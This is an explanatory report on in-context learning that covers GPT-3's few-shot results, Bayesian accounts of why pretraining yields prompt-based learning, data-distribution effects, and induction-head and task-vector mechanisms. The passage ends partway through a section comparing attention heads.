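# Meta-learning through prompts: can instructions and examples teach a fixed language model a new task?

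## What does it mean for a fixed model to learn from a prompt?

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Developers train it by adjusting billions of numbers inside it, called weights, which then stay fixed in ordinary use. A fixed model can still behave differently when its prompt, the text a user gives it, includes an instruction or a few worked examples. Researchers call this in-context learning. The term dates from 2020, and researchers have argued ever since about whether the process counts as learning.

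### What the model computes

A model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, put the size of that vocabulary on the order of ten thousand entries. Given "The capital of Germany is", an example from *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026), the model should assign the highest probability to Berlin, a much smaller one to Bonn and a smaller one still to Paris. In symbols, the output is

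$$p_\theta(x_i \mid x_0,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

where $x_0,\dots,x_{i-1}$ is the context (all the text the model can read at that moment), $x_i$ is a candidate for the next token, and $\theta$ stands for the weights. A longer answer comes from repetition. As *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) sets out, the system picks a likely token, appends it to the context and runs the same computation again.

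A fixed model holds information in its weights and its activations. The weights hold what the model learned in training and are the same for every user and every prompt. Most of that learning comes from pretraining, the long first phase in which the model learns to predict text, and some may come from fine-tuning, further training that changes the weights again. The activations are intermediate results that the model computes afresh for each text, and a prompt affects a fixed model only through them. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each new token adds two vectors to a memory that the model uses when it processes later tokens. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, point out that this memory grows with the length of the text, so practical systems set a maximum length and discard whatever falls outside it.

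### One task, three prompts

Suppose someone invents a rule for sorting words: go by the last letter, but put animals at the end. A prompt can convey the rule with an instruction, which is a statement of what to do:

```
Put the words in alphabetical order of their last letters,
but always put an animal last.
milk, crab, bread →
```

It can convey the same rule with demonstrations, which are worked examples:

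```
river, cloud, stone → cloud, stone, river
lamp, wolf, tin → tin, lamp, wolf
milk, crab, bread →
```

Or it can do both:

```
Put the words in alphabetical order of their last letters,
but always put an animal last.
river, cloud, stone → cloud, stone, river
lamp, wolf, tin → tin, lamp, wolf
milk, crab, bread →
```

The right answer is "bread, milk, crab". Ordinary alphabetical order would give "bread, crab, milk", and a model that learned to sort by last letter but missed the part about animals would write "crab, bread, milk". The answer therefore shows how much of the rule the model learned.

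The instruction works only if the model can already use phrases like "last letters" and "animal", but it covers cases that no example shows. It leaves the form of the answer a little open, since a model might reply with a numbered list or a polite sentence. Demonstrations fix the form, but the model must infer the rule, and two examples fit more than one. The wolf may have gone last because it is an animal or because it is alive. For the new input "fern, salt, cup", the first rule gives "fern, cup, salt" and the second gives "cup, salt, fern". Choosing between them requires the instruction, because the demonstrations fit both.

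Much of the theory of in-context learning deals only with learning from examples. In *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) argue that the term should also cover adapting to an instruction, an explanation or an assigned role. They note that a task description alone sometimes works nearly as well as a handful of examples, and that combining the two often works better than either alone. Their broader definition suits this report because most people who try to teach a model a task do so by describing it.

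### Learning in two loops

Meta-learning trains a system on many tasks so that it can learn further tasks quickly. The idea is older than language models. In his diploma thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning*, Schmidhuber (1987) proposed that a learning system should treat every problem as at least two: solving it, and improving the strategies it uses to solve problems. He envisioned a program that rewrites its own strategies, but conceded that the computers available to him were clearly not powerful enough for the more ambitious version.

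Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell built a version in 2001 that is much closer to today's models. They trained a recurrent neural network, one that carries an internal state from step to step, on quadratic functions. At each step the network received a new input together with the correct output for the previous input, and had to predict the next output. To predict well, it had to use the pairs it had seen so far to narrow down which function had produced them, and keep the result in its internal state. Gradient descent slowly adjusted the weights across many functions (the outer loop), while the network adapted to each function within a single sequence by changing only its state (the inner loop). After training, the inner loop could fit a quadratic much faster than backpropagation, the standard procedure that had been used to train the network's weights.

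*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) applied this picture to language. It presented GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, and called the model's inner loop "in-context learning". The outer loop was pretraining. The tasks came from ordinary text rather than from a set assembled for the purpose, because ordinary text sometimes repeats a small task several times in one passage, as a glossary or a page of sums does. The usual method at the time was to fine-tune a model on thousands of labelled examples for each new task. Brown and colleagues instead put between 10 and 100 demonstrations into the prompt, as many as would fit in a context of 2,048 tokens, and called this "few-shot". "One-shot" meant an instruction with one demonstration, and "zero-shot" meant an instruction alone.

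Brown and colleagues made some of their tasks artificial on purpose. In one, GPT-3 had to recover a word after someone had inserted a random punctuation mark or space between each pair of letters. It recovered 8% of the words with an instruction alone, 45% with one demonstration and 67% in the few-shot condition, with a hundred demonstrations. On TriviaQA, which contains general-knowledge questions, it scored 64%, 68% and 71% in the same three conditions. This difference makes sense because a few sample questions cannot supply the facts needed to answer other questions. That knowledge must come from pretraining, whereas the symbol-removal examples seem to supply most of what the model needs. Brown and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 did appear to learn the artificial tasks at test time.

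That inference is weaker than it looks, because a model may score low without examples even if it has the skill, when the bare instruction fails to call it up. The same paper acknowledges that without examples, even people can be unsure what format is wanted. It deliberately uses "meta-learning" as a neutral term, which a footnote explains covers both a model that learns a task from scratch while reading the prompt and one that recognises a pattern from training.

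### Recognising a task and learning one

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, gave the two possibilities names and definitions. Task recognition means using the prompt to identify a task the model can already do. Their example is a prompt with film reviews, each followed by "The sentiment is positive" or "The sentiment is negative". Text of that kind is common in pretraining data, so the reviews and the two labels are enough to give the task away, whichever label stands beside whichever review. Formally, a model that relies on recognition alone satisfies

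$$p_\theta(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i, y_i\}) = p_\theta(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\})$$

where the $x_i$ are the example inputs, the $y_i$ their labels, and $y$ the label for a new input $x_{\text{test}}$. The pairing of inputs with labels has dropped out of the right-hand side. Such a model would classify a new review just as well after reading "The movie is great. The sentiment is negative."

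Task learning means using the prompt to acquire an input-output rule that the model did not already have. For this, the examples must pair inputs with the right outputs. If someone scrambled the outputs in the sorting examples above, no reader could work out the rule.

Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the line between recognizing a task and learning one is less firm than the definitions suggest. A model that seems to pick up a new rule may be mapping the examples onto concepts from pretraining, which they say could be "an advanced form" of recognition. In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) reached a similar view from theory. They concluded that when pretraining data is a mixture of hidden tasks, in-context learning is more about identifying the task than learning it.

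### Can there be learning if no weight changes?

In an interview for The Gradient's *In-Context Learning, In Context*, Sewon Min, who has studied how demonstrations work, objected to the word "learning". She argued that if learning means gaining an intrinsic ability that wasn't there before, it has to involve gradient updates, the changes training makes to the weights. In her view, whatever happens at test time is a consequence of what the model learned in pretraining.

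A language model with fixed weights computes a fixed function, and the prompt is part of its input. A fixed function can still be a learning method. Fitting a straight line by least squares, for example, takes a set of points and a new input and returns a prediction, using a formula that never changes. It counts as a learning method because of how the prediction depends on the points. Giving different outputs for different inputs isn't enough, since a pocket calculator does that without learning anything. If pretraining has produced weights that compute a function like least squares, then the weights are the learning procedure, and the activations contain what the model has learned from a particular prompt. Only experiments can show whether the weights compute such a function, and for which tasks.

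A prompt leaves a model's weights unchanged, but it can have the same effect as a small change to them. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) showed in *Learning without training* that running a transformer block with a context gives mathematically the same result as running it without the context but with slightly altered weights in one of its layers. This answers the objection that a model cannot, in principle, learn while its weights are fixed. It does not show that the model has learned anything new, since a temporary change of weights could just as easily select an old skill as build a new one.

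Lampinen and colleagues use the term "in-context learning" broadly. For them, training produces some kind of in-context learning whenever earlier parts of a sequence contain information that would help the best possible predictor and that the current item and its position don't provide. Storing a pattern and repeating it later qualifies, though they grant that this hardly seems to count as learning. In-context learning certainly exists under a definition this broad. de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, likewise accepts that the process fits the mathematical definition of learning, but reports from large-scale tests that its ability to generalise to unseen tasks is limited. Niu et al. (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, conclude that it is more than memorisation of the training text but less than an independent symbolic algorithm. The claim worth debating is the narrower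 one that a prompt can teach a fixed model a new task.

### Four tests

Evidence for the narrower claim has to show that the task is new to the model and that the behaviour depends on the content of the prompt, extends to new inputs, and lasts.

Novelty is the hardest of these to establish, because few outsiders can search a model's training data and even its developers can search only for particular strings. For three-digit arithmetic, Brown and colleagues searched GPT-3's training text for their test problems and found 17 of 2,000 additions and 2 of 2,000 subtractions. This is good evidence that the model had not memorised the answers, but it doesn't show that addition was new to the model, since the web is full of other sums. A task can also be new to the inner loop even though training has prepared the weights for it, as when Hochreiter's network was given a new quadratic function after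 training on many others. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), a review of work on how neural networks combine familiar parts, makes the same observation about a later meta-learning experiment. In the invented sorting rule, too, letters, alphabetical order and animals are all familiar, and only their combination is new. Novelty therefore comes in degrees. Brown and colleagues describe a spectrum from a task that appeared in training in exactly the same form, through a familiar task in an unfamiliar format, to a skill learned entirely from nothing. They add that it is also unclear how much people learn from nothing.

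An experimenter can check whether a model's answer depends on the prompt by changing the rule and keeping everything else the same. If the instruction now asks for reverse alphabetical order of last letters, still with animals at the end, the answer for "milk, crab, bread" should change from "bread, milk, crab" to "milk, bread, crab". A model that still gives the old answer isn't following the instruction. For demonstrations, the experimenter can scramble the labels. A classifier that performs equally well with right and wrong labels has recognised the task rather than learned it from the labels.

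A model that answers correctly on new inputs can't just be copying the demonstrations, but how much its success shows depends on how different the new inputs are. Three more short English words are a mild challenge. A list of twenty words, or a list in another language, is out-of-distribution with respect to the demonstrations, meaning it differs from them in some way that could matter. If the model succeeded on the shorter list but failed on the longer one, that would suggest it had learned something narrower than the rule. Difference from the training data matters too. In *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that models could learn arbitrary new labels from a prompt only when the data otherwise resembled their training data. They therefore doubt that learning such labels is evidence of learning a new task.

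Duration covers both whether the behaviour holds while the instruction is still in the context, even after pages of other conversation, and whether anything remains once the text is gone. Because the weights are fixed and the activations are discarded, nothing remains unless someone stores the text and supplies it again or trains its effect into the weights. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares current models to patients with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but cannot form new long-term ones. Duration is the easiest of the four requirements to dispute, since someone who picks up a card game at a party and has forgotten it a week later did learn it for the evening. How long the behaviour needs to last depends on the task. A rule for sorting one list has to hold for a single reply, while a rule about which customer records an assistant may disclose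 has to hold through every conversation.

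## Why does training on text produce a model that learns from its prompt?

Pretraining rewards a model only for predicting the next token, not for using demonstrations or following instructions. Yet GPT-3 could pick up an artificial task such as removing stray symbols from a word. The usual explanation is that using the context reduces prediction error. Text comes from many different sources and activities, so a model that can infer from the first paragraph what kind of text it is processing will predict the second more accurately. Probability theory can make this argument exact.

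### Minimising error over many tasks

The theory dates from 2019, and Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, apply it to prompts. They define a task as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens. A coin that lands heads 20% of the time is a task in this sense, because it makes some sequences of heads and tails more likely than others. Training repeats four steps:

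1. Clear the model's context.
2. Draw a task $\tau$ at random from a distribution $P(\tau)$.
3. Generate a sequence $x_1,\dots,x_N$ from that task.
4. Adjust the weights slightly to reduce the prediction error on the sequence.

The model receives the sequence but never $\tau$ itself. The error in the last step is the log loss,

$$\mathcal{L}_\theta(x_{1:N}) = -\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(x_n \mid x_{<n})$$

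where $x_{<n}$ stands for all the tokens before the $n$-th. The loss is zero if the model gives probability 1 to every token that actually comes next, and a confident mistake adds a lot to it.

To find the lowest average loss that any model could reach, start with how often each sequence turns up in training. That frequency is a mixture over all the tasks:

$$\xi(x_{1:N}) = \int P(x_{1:N} \mid \tau)\, P(\tau)\, d\tau$$

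Now compare a model $p_\theta$ with a predictor that uses these true frequencies. The model's average loss is higher by

$$\mathbb{E}_\xi[-\log p_\theta(x_{1:N})] - \mathbb{E}_\xi[-\log \xi(x_{1:N})] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\xi \,\|\, p_\theta) \ge 0$$

The right-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. Every reduction in the average loss therefore brings the model closer to $\xi$ by this measure, and no model can achieve a lower average loss than $\xi$ unless it is given the task.

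The last step is to write $\xi$ as a next-token predictor:

$$\xi(x_n \mid x_{<n}) = \int P(x_n \mid x_{<n}, \tau)\, P(\tau \mid x_{<n})\, d\tau, \qquad P(\tau \mid x_{<n}) \propto P(x_{<n} \mid \tau)\, P(\tau)$$

The second formula is Bayes' rule. The prior, $P(\tau)$, is how common task $\tau$ is in training, and the posterior, $P(\tau \mid x_{<n})$, is how probable that task is given the tokens so far. The best predictor averages the predictions under each task, weighted by the task's posterior probability.

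This integral is often impossible to compute directly, but ordinary gradient descent on the log loss pushes the network towards the same predictions. If the network is flexible enough to represent $\xi$ and training converges, its output nearly matches that of an explicit Bayesian predictor. The shift from prior to posterior then takes place in the activations while the weights stay fixed.

### A predictor for coins

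Suppose every training sequence comes from a different coin, and every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After $n$ flips with $h$ heads, the posterior probability of a bias $\tau$ is proportional to $\tau^h(1-\tau)^{n-h}$. Averaging $\tau$ over that posterior gives the probability that the next flip is heads:

$$\frac{h+1}{n+2}$$

With the same weights, the model gives heads a probability of 1/2 before any flips, 3/12 (0.25) after 2 heads in 10 flips, and 0.21 after 20 heads in 100. The raw frequency after 10 flips is lower, at 0.2, but coins with a bias above 0.2 also produce two heads in ten fairly often. Among all the training sequences with two heads in the first ten flips, the eleventh flip is heads a quarter of the time, so predicting 0.25 minimizes the average loss.

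Genewein and colleagues trained a small transformer and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, on sequences of 100 such flips. They reduced each network's activations to their two main dimensions. One tracked the number of flips so far and the other the ratio of heads to tails, which together are all the formula needs. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020) had already reported that recurrent networks closely match Bayes-optimal agents in behaviour and approximately match them in the structure of their internal states.

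The result depends heavily on which coins the training included. Suppose a second predictor were trained on only two kinds of coin, with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, in equal numbers. Each tail would multiply its odds in favour of the 0.2 coin by four, and each head would divide them by four.

| Flips so far | Training on every bias | Training on two coins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 heads in 10 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
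| 20 heads in 100 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 52 heads in 100 | 0.52 | 0.80 |

The second predictor reaches the right answer sooner if the coin is one of the two, but it can be badly wrong if the coin is fair. Four more heads than tails are enough for it to assign nearly all its probability to the 0.8 coin. Each predictor is optimal for its own training data. A task with zero prior probability keeps zero posterior probability whatever the context, which limits what prompts can do for an ideal predictor.

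### From coins to text

Web text doesn't come with a list of tasks. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), Xie and colleagues proposed that each document has a hidden "concept" that acts like the coin. A concept includes a document's topic, its format and the typical relations between its words, according to a post from the Stanford AI Lab. A page of frequently asked questions, for instance, alternates between questions and answers. To predict the later parts of the page well, a model has to infer the concept from the earlier parts. A prompt full of demonstrations is a bit like such a page, and the model can use the same inference to identify the task that the demonstrations share.

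Prompts don't read like ordinary documents, though. A prompt built from unrelated news stories may put a sentence about American football straight after one about circulation revenue in Finland, a jump that is very rare in ordinary text. Xie and colleagues treated these jumps as noise. They proved, in a simplified setting, that the model still gives the right answer as the number of examples grows, provided the evidence within the examples outweighs the noise between them. The proof assumes that the model fits its training distribution exactly.

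They also built GINC, a synthetic dataset whose documents contain hidden concepts. Both transformers and LSTMs learned in context after training on it, and this depended on the hidden concepts. Since two different kinds of network learned to do this, the structure of the data seems to matter more than the design of the transformer.

This account seems to limit a model to retrieving tasks it has stored. The Stanford post suggests extending it by treating a concept as a combination of several hidden variables, such as one for syntax and one for meaning. Inference could then arrive at a combination that never occurred in training, and the invented sorting rule might be one. The post leaves the details to future work. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) makes the general claim in its title, but its account covers only prompts that resemble the training data.

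A more recent theory separates two reasons why a model may give a poor answer. Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, study models that predict numbers from examples and measure the average squared error. That error splits exactly into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{Bayes gap} + \text{posterior variance}$$

The Bayes gap is the difference between the trained model and the ideal Bayesian predictor. The posterior variance is the uncertainty that remains even for the ideal predictor because the prompt contains limited evidence, so more training can't reduce it. After 2 heads in 10 flips, for example, the estimate of 0.25 for the coin's bias has a standard error of about 0.12, which more flips can reduce.

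For a simplified transformer, Wakayama and Suzuki derived an upper limit on the Bayes gap that falls as the number of training prompts and the number of examples in each increase, down to a floor set by the size of the model. In their analysis of training data that mixes several types of task, such as straight lines and more complicated curves, uncertainty about the type shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate, leaving only the difficulty of the task itself. The odds between the two coins can grow in a similar way, by a factor of four per flip. Their transformer gives every example equal weight, so the order of the examples cannot matter, which suits independent demonstrations better than a paragraph of instructions.

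### Where the idealisation may fail

Genewein and colleagues give several reasons a large model might fall short of the Bayesian ideal. The network may be unable to represent the ideal predictor, the training data is finite, gradient descent may reach a worse solution, and a prompt may be unlike anything in training. They expect better models to come closer to the ideal.

That expectation is reasonable for ordinary text but less so for unusual prompts. The excess loss is an average over training sequences, so contexts that almost never occur in training contribute almost nothing to it. A model can therefore get very close to the minimum loss and still make predictions in those contexts that are far from Bayesian. People who invent a task to test a model are trying to write a context of this kind.

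The theory is also hard to test at full scale. With coins, researchers can compare a network's output with an exact formula. They have no such formula for web text because nobody knows what the tasks are or how common each one is, and a sufficiently strange prior could make many different answers look optimal. The Bayesian argument explains well why the ability should appear at all, but it is much less useful for predicting what a particular large model will do with a particular new task, which depends heavily on the make-up of the training data.

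### Which training data produce the ability

A model can sometimes predict well without much help from the context because it has stored the answer in its weights, which researchers call in-weights learning. If "Paris" follows "the capital of France is" in thousands of training documents, the earlier paragraphs of any one document add little to the prediction. Context helps most when the model hasn't stored what it needs to predict the text.

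Language often creates that situation. In 2022 Stephanie Chan and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of images and labels, and found that in-context learning emerged when the data was bursty and long-tailed. Burstiness means that an item tends to recur close together, as a surname does in a news story. A long tail means that a few items are common and many are rare. If a surname occurs in only two training documents, the weights will hold next to nothing about its owner, but the first sentence of the article may have introduced her as the treasurer. *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning* (Reddy, 2024) describes burstiness as inherent in language.

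People seem to respond to training data in a similar way. In *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026) taught a rule to 530 people and to transformers, then tested whether they applied it to new cases or relied on memory of old ones. Changing the diversity and redundancy of the training examples affected people and transformers in very similar ways.

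The number of tasks also matters. Raventós and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on linear regression problems and found that the number of different problems in training influenced whether the model could solve new ones from the same distribution. But even a large set of problems can be nearly identical, so in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) varied how much the problems differed.

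Goddard and colleagues used tasks that were each a linear function of ten inputs, $y = w^\top x$, where the vector $w$ has length 1. Each task is therefore a point on a sphere in ten-dimensional space. The model read up to 50 pairs of $x$ and $y$ and had to predict outputs. They drew the training tasks from a cap around one pole of the sphere and varied the angle from the pole to the edge of the cap, from 15° up to 180°, where the cap covers the whole sphere. They then tested the models on tasks from all over the sphere.

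Models trained on tasks from a cap extending less than about 120° from the pole did well on new tasks inside the cap and worse outside it. When the cap extended beyond about 120°, the error was low everywhere, including in regions with no training tasks. Adding noise to the outputs moved the transition to about 135°.

An ideal Bayesian predictor would give zero prior probability to every direction outside the cap, so for a task near the opposite pole it could do no better than the closest direction inside. The transformers did better because they had not become the ideal predictor for their training data. A departure from the Bayesian solution can therefore help with new tasks. On short prompts, the models with small caps also predicted tasks inside the cap more accurately than ordinary least squares. The two-coin predictor has the same advantage over the one that allows for every bias.

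In ten dimensions, the 120° cap that the training tasks came from contains about 94% of all directions, which makes the result less impressive. The models did extrapolate, since the opposite pole is 60° from the nearest training task. But every task was linear, so the experiment shows that a transformer can extend a family of tasks beyond the members it was trained on, which is a smaller achievement than learning a new kind of task.

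### Two circuits and a fading ability

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (*Physical Review X*, November 2026), Gibson, Cui and Reddy looked inside a small model to see how diversity has its effect. They trained a two-layer transformer to predict sequences from a fixed set of $K$ Markov chains, which are random processes that move between states. Each chain had ten states and a table with the probability of every move from one state to the next.

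The model can make these predictions well in two ways. It can find earlier occurrences of the current state in the sequence and count what came next, which works for any chain. Or it can identify which of the $K$ training chains produced the sequence and use that chain's table, stored in its weights. Identification needs a shorter sequence, but it fails on a chain that wasn't in training. Identification is a clear case of task recognition, while counting is a modest form of task learning. Gibson and colleagues traced each method to a separate circuit, which is a set of connected components inside the network.

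The number of chains determined which circuit the model ended up with. Below about 94 chains, the model memorised them and never learned to handle new ones. Above that number, the counting circuit formed first and the model could predict chains it had never encountered. With fewer than about 7,000 chains, the model lost this ability after enough further training because it memorised its chains. Gibson and colleagues expect the ability to last above 7,000, but they extrapolated that figure from the time memorisation took, so it is less certain than the lower threshold.

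The two thresholds have different causes. The lower one, above which the ability appears, depends on which circuit develops faster. It roughly doubled when the researchers slowed the counting circuit's training, and rose about tenfold when they sped up memorisation by giving the network the identity of each chain. The upper one, above which the ability lasts, appears to reflect how many tables the network can store and retrieve. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) had attributed the switch to generalisation to relative learning speeds rather than limited capacity. The newer evidence helps settle the disagreement over whether speed or capacity is responsible, because it links each to a different threshold.

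In 2023, Singh and colleagues found that a transformer could acquire in-context learning and then lose it as training went on (*The transient nature of emergent in-context learning in transformers*). Testing such a model only at the end of training would not reveal that it had ever had the ability.

In *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2025) propose that models learn from context because some classes of items are rare in the training data. They analysed a simplified model with a gate that chooses between a prediction from the context and one from the weights. While a class is rare, the context gives the better prediction. As training continues, examples of the class accumulate until the weights can predict it too. If the prediction from the weights is better in the long run, the gate starts to favour it and in-context learning declines. This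 doesn't fully account for the case that Singh and colleagues examined, in which both methods could in theory perform equally well.

It is unclear how much of this applies to large language models. They train on far more than 7,000 kinds of document but have far more capacity to memorise, so neither of the thresholds for Markov chains applies to them directly. New names and new combinations of tasks keep appearing in text, which should help preserve the ability to learn from the prompt, whereas repeated training on the same documents could weaken it. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) argues that in-context learning is best thought of as a mixture of algorithms, and that it may be impossible to make claims about it that hold in every setting.

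### Training a model to learn from prompts

Pretraining produces in-context learning as a by-product, but developers can also train for it directly. In 2021, Min and colleagues did this with MetaICL, a method that fine-tunes a pretrained language model on a large collection of tasks. Each training step puts several demonstrations of one task into the context, adds a new input and adjusts the weights to make the correct output more probable. This is the same loop as in the coin example, with real language tasks in place of coins. After training, with its weights fixed, the model learned tasks outside the collection from demonstrations better than a model without the extra training did. A diverse collection of training tasks was important to the improvement.

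Instruction tuning applies the same idea to instructions. Developers fine-tune a model on many tasks, each with a description such as "Write a summary about the given article", followed by the input and a good response, so that it can follow descriptions of tasks outside the collection. The Stanford post reports that models with this training perform unseen tasks very well. In its Bayesian explanation, a demonstration is indirect evidence of the task, whereas an instruction nearly states it. In the sorting example, the instruction resolved an ambiguity that the demonstrations had left.

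An instruction can do this only if the model has learned what usually follows an instruction, which web text does not show reliably. After "Put these words in alphabetical order of their last letters", the next line on a web page might be the answer or the second exercise on a worksheet, so a model that predicts web text well should give both continuations some probability. Instruction tuning makes the answer much more likely by changing the weights, so that a later prompt starts from a different prior. The GPT-3 model that Brown and colleagues tested in 2020 had no instruction tuning, which may partly explain its low score on symbol removal when given only an instruction.

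## What changes inside the model while it reads a prompt?

Whatever a fixed model picks up from a prompt must be in its activations. Researchers have studied these by switching off parts of the network, moving activations from one run into another, and comparing the model's predictions with those of known learning methods.

### How attention moves information

In a transformer, each token starts as a vector (a list of numbers) and passes through a stack of layers. A layer has several attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, followed by a small network that processes each token's vector separately. A head computes a query $q$ from the current token's vector. It also computes a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$ from every token so far, and these are the two vectors that each token adds to the model's memory. The head then compares the query with the keys and returns an average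 of the values:

$$\text{output} = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{\,q\cdot k_i}}{\sum_j e^{\,q\cdot k_j}}$$

The better a token's key matches the query, the larger its share $\alpha_i$ of the average. A formula called softmax turns the products $q\cdot k_i$ into these shares, though real models rescale the products first. The layer adds the output to the current token's vector. Training fixes how a head computes queries, keys and values, but the shares depend on the text, so one head can retrieve different information from different prompts.

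### Completing a repeated pattern

The simplest well-understood case is copying. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied a pair of heads that can continue a sequence the model has never met before. Suppose each word in this prompt is one token:

```
fig map oak tin fig
```

If the pattern repeats, the next word is "map". The two heads find it as follows:

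1. In an early layer, the first head copies the identity of each token into the vector of the token after it. The vector at "map" now also records that "fig" came just before.
2. In a later layer, the second head works on the final "fig". Its query matches any position that comes just after a "fig", so "map" gets nearly the whole share. Olsson and colleagues call this second head an induction head.
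3. The value at that position carries the word "map", and the head's output makes "map" more probable as the next token.

The system then appends "map" and repeats the process. The query now matches the position after "map", which gives "oak", and the next round gives "tin". The two heads apply the rule "if B followed A before, predict B after A" to any tokens A and B, so Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by testing models on repeated strings of random tokens.

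Exact copying is of limited use with demonstrations. After "cat → cats, dog → dogs, fox →", it can produce "cats" or "dogs", because those words followed the earlier arrows. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads in large models also match similar tokens, and that circuits of this kind account for most in-context learning.

To test this, they followed 34 transformers through training and measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Most of the in-context learning appeared in one short phase early in training, just as induction heads formed. When the researchers altered the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement shifted to match. Switching the heads off in small models removed much of the in-context learning. The researchers acknowledged that their evidence for large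 models was only correlational. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) later analysed mathematically how these heads form in a simplified transformer, and found that the time they take to form grows with the square of the context length.

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a direct test on somewhat larger models, which had to predict artificial token sequences. With their induction heads switched off, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance, and a model with 3 billion got much worse. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference. The induction heads are clearly necessary for this task, but it involves recurring sequences, where one would expect them to matter most.

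### A task in one vector

The prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →" calls for "Yellow". Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, asked whether a model first condenses the demonstrations into a representation of the task that has nothing to do with corn. They tested this by moving a vector between two runs:

1. Run the model on the demonstrations with a dummy input at the end: "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →".
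2. Save the vector at the last arrow, partway up the stack of layers. This is the task vector.
3. Start a new run that contains only "Corn →".
4. At the same layer, overwrite the arrow's vector with the saved one, and let the remaining layers finish.

The second run contains no demonstrations, so the saved vector is its only source of information about the task. Across 18 simple tasks and seven models, this procedure kept 80–90% of the accuracy the models reached with demonstrations in the prompt. Without the vector, accuracy was 10–20%.

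Hendel and colleagues also gave LLaMA demonstrations of one task, picking the last item in a list, while inserting a vector for another, picking the first. The model picked the first item 78% of the time, so its later layers seem to rely mainly on the vector even when the prompt demonstrates a different task. The researchers also used the model's output step to translate the vectors into words. The top ten words for the French-to-English translation vector included "English", which had not appeared in the prompt.

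Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced a similar vector to particular heads. They first averaged each head's output over many prompts for a task. Then they ran the model on prompts with shuffled labels, which hide the task, and replaced one head's output at a time with its average from the good prompts. If the right answer became more probable, that head was carrying information about the task. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, they kept the ten most influential of 448 heads and added up their averages:

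$$v_t = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a_j^{\,t}$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of chosen heads, $\bar a_j^{\,t}$ is the average output of head $j$ on task $t$, and $v_t$ is the function vector. The researchers then add $v_t$ to the last token's vector about a third of the way through the network.

| Model | Input without demonstrations | Same input plus function vector |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion weights) | 5.5% | 57.5% |
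| Llama 2 (70 billion weights) | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These figures are averages over six tasks, such as giving antonyms, capitals and past tenses, counting only questions that the model could answer with ten demonstrations. The vector also works in ordinary prose. After 'The word "x", means', GPT-J almost never continued with an antonym of x, but it did so 55% of the time when the antonym vector was added. Adding the vector in a late layer had far less effect, which suggests that it triggers a procedure in the layers that follow rather than containing the answers itself. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) likewise describes function vectors as tending to arise in the middle layers and as robust to changes in the prompt.

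For simple tasks, a single vector can replace a set of demonstrations. It is less clear whether this works for more complicated tasks. Hendel and colleagues tested only tasks whose answer is a single token, which excludes the invented sorting rule. Todd and colleagues had some success adding two vectors to obtain a combined task, but it was limited. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the demonstrations. If so, it would work much like one blended example and might not capture a rule with an exception.

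The experiments also can't separate task learning from task recognition, since pretraining text is full of capitals and antonyms.

### Which heads do the work

Induction heads and function-vector heads are competing explanations of how models use demonstrations. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared them in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. The two groups hardly overlap, but heads that score high on one measure tend to score fairly high on the other, so switching off induction heads could also disable some function-vector heads. To avoid this, Yin and Steinhardt kept the top 2% of one group active whenever they switched off the other.

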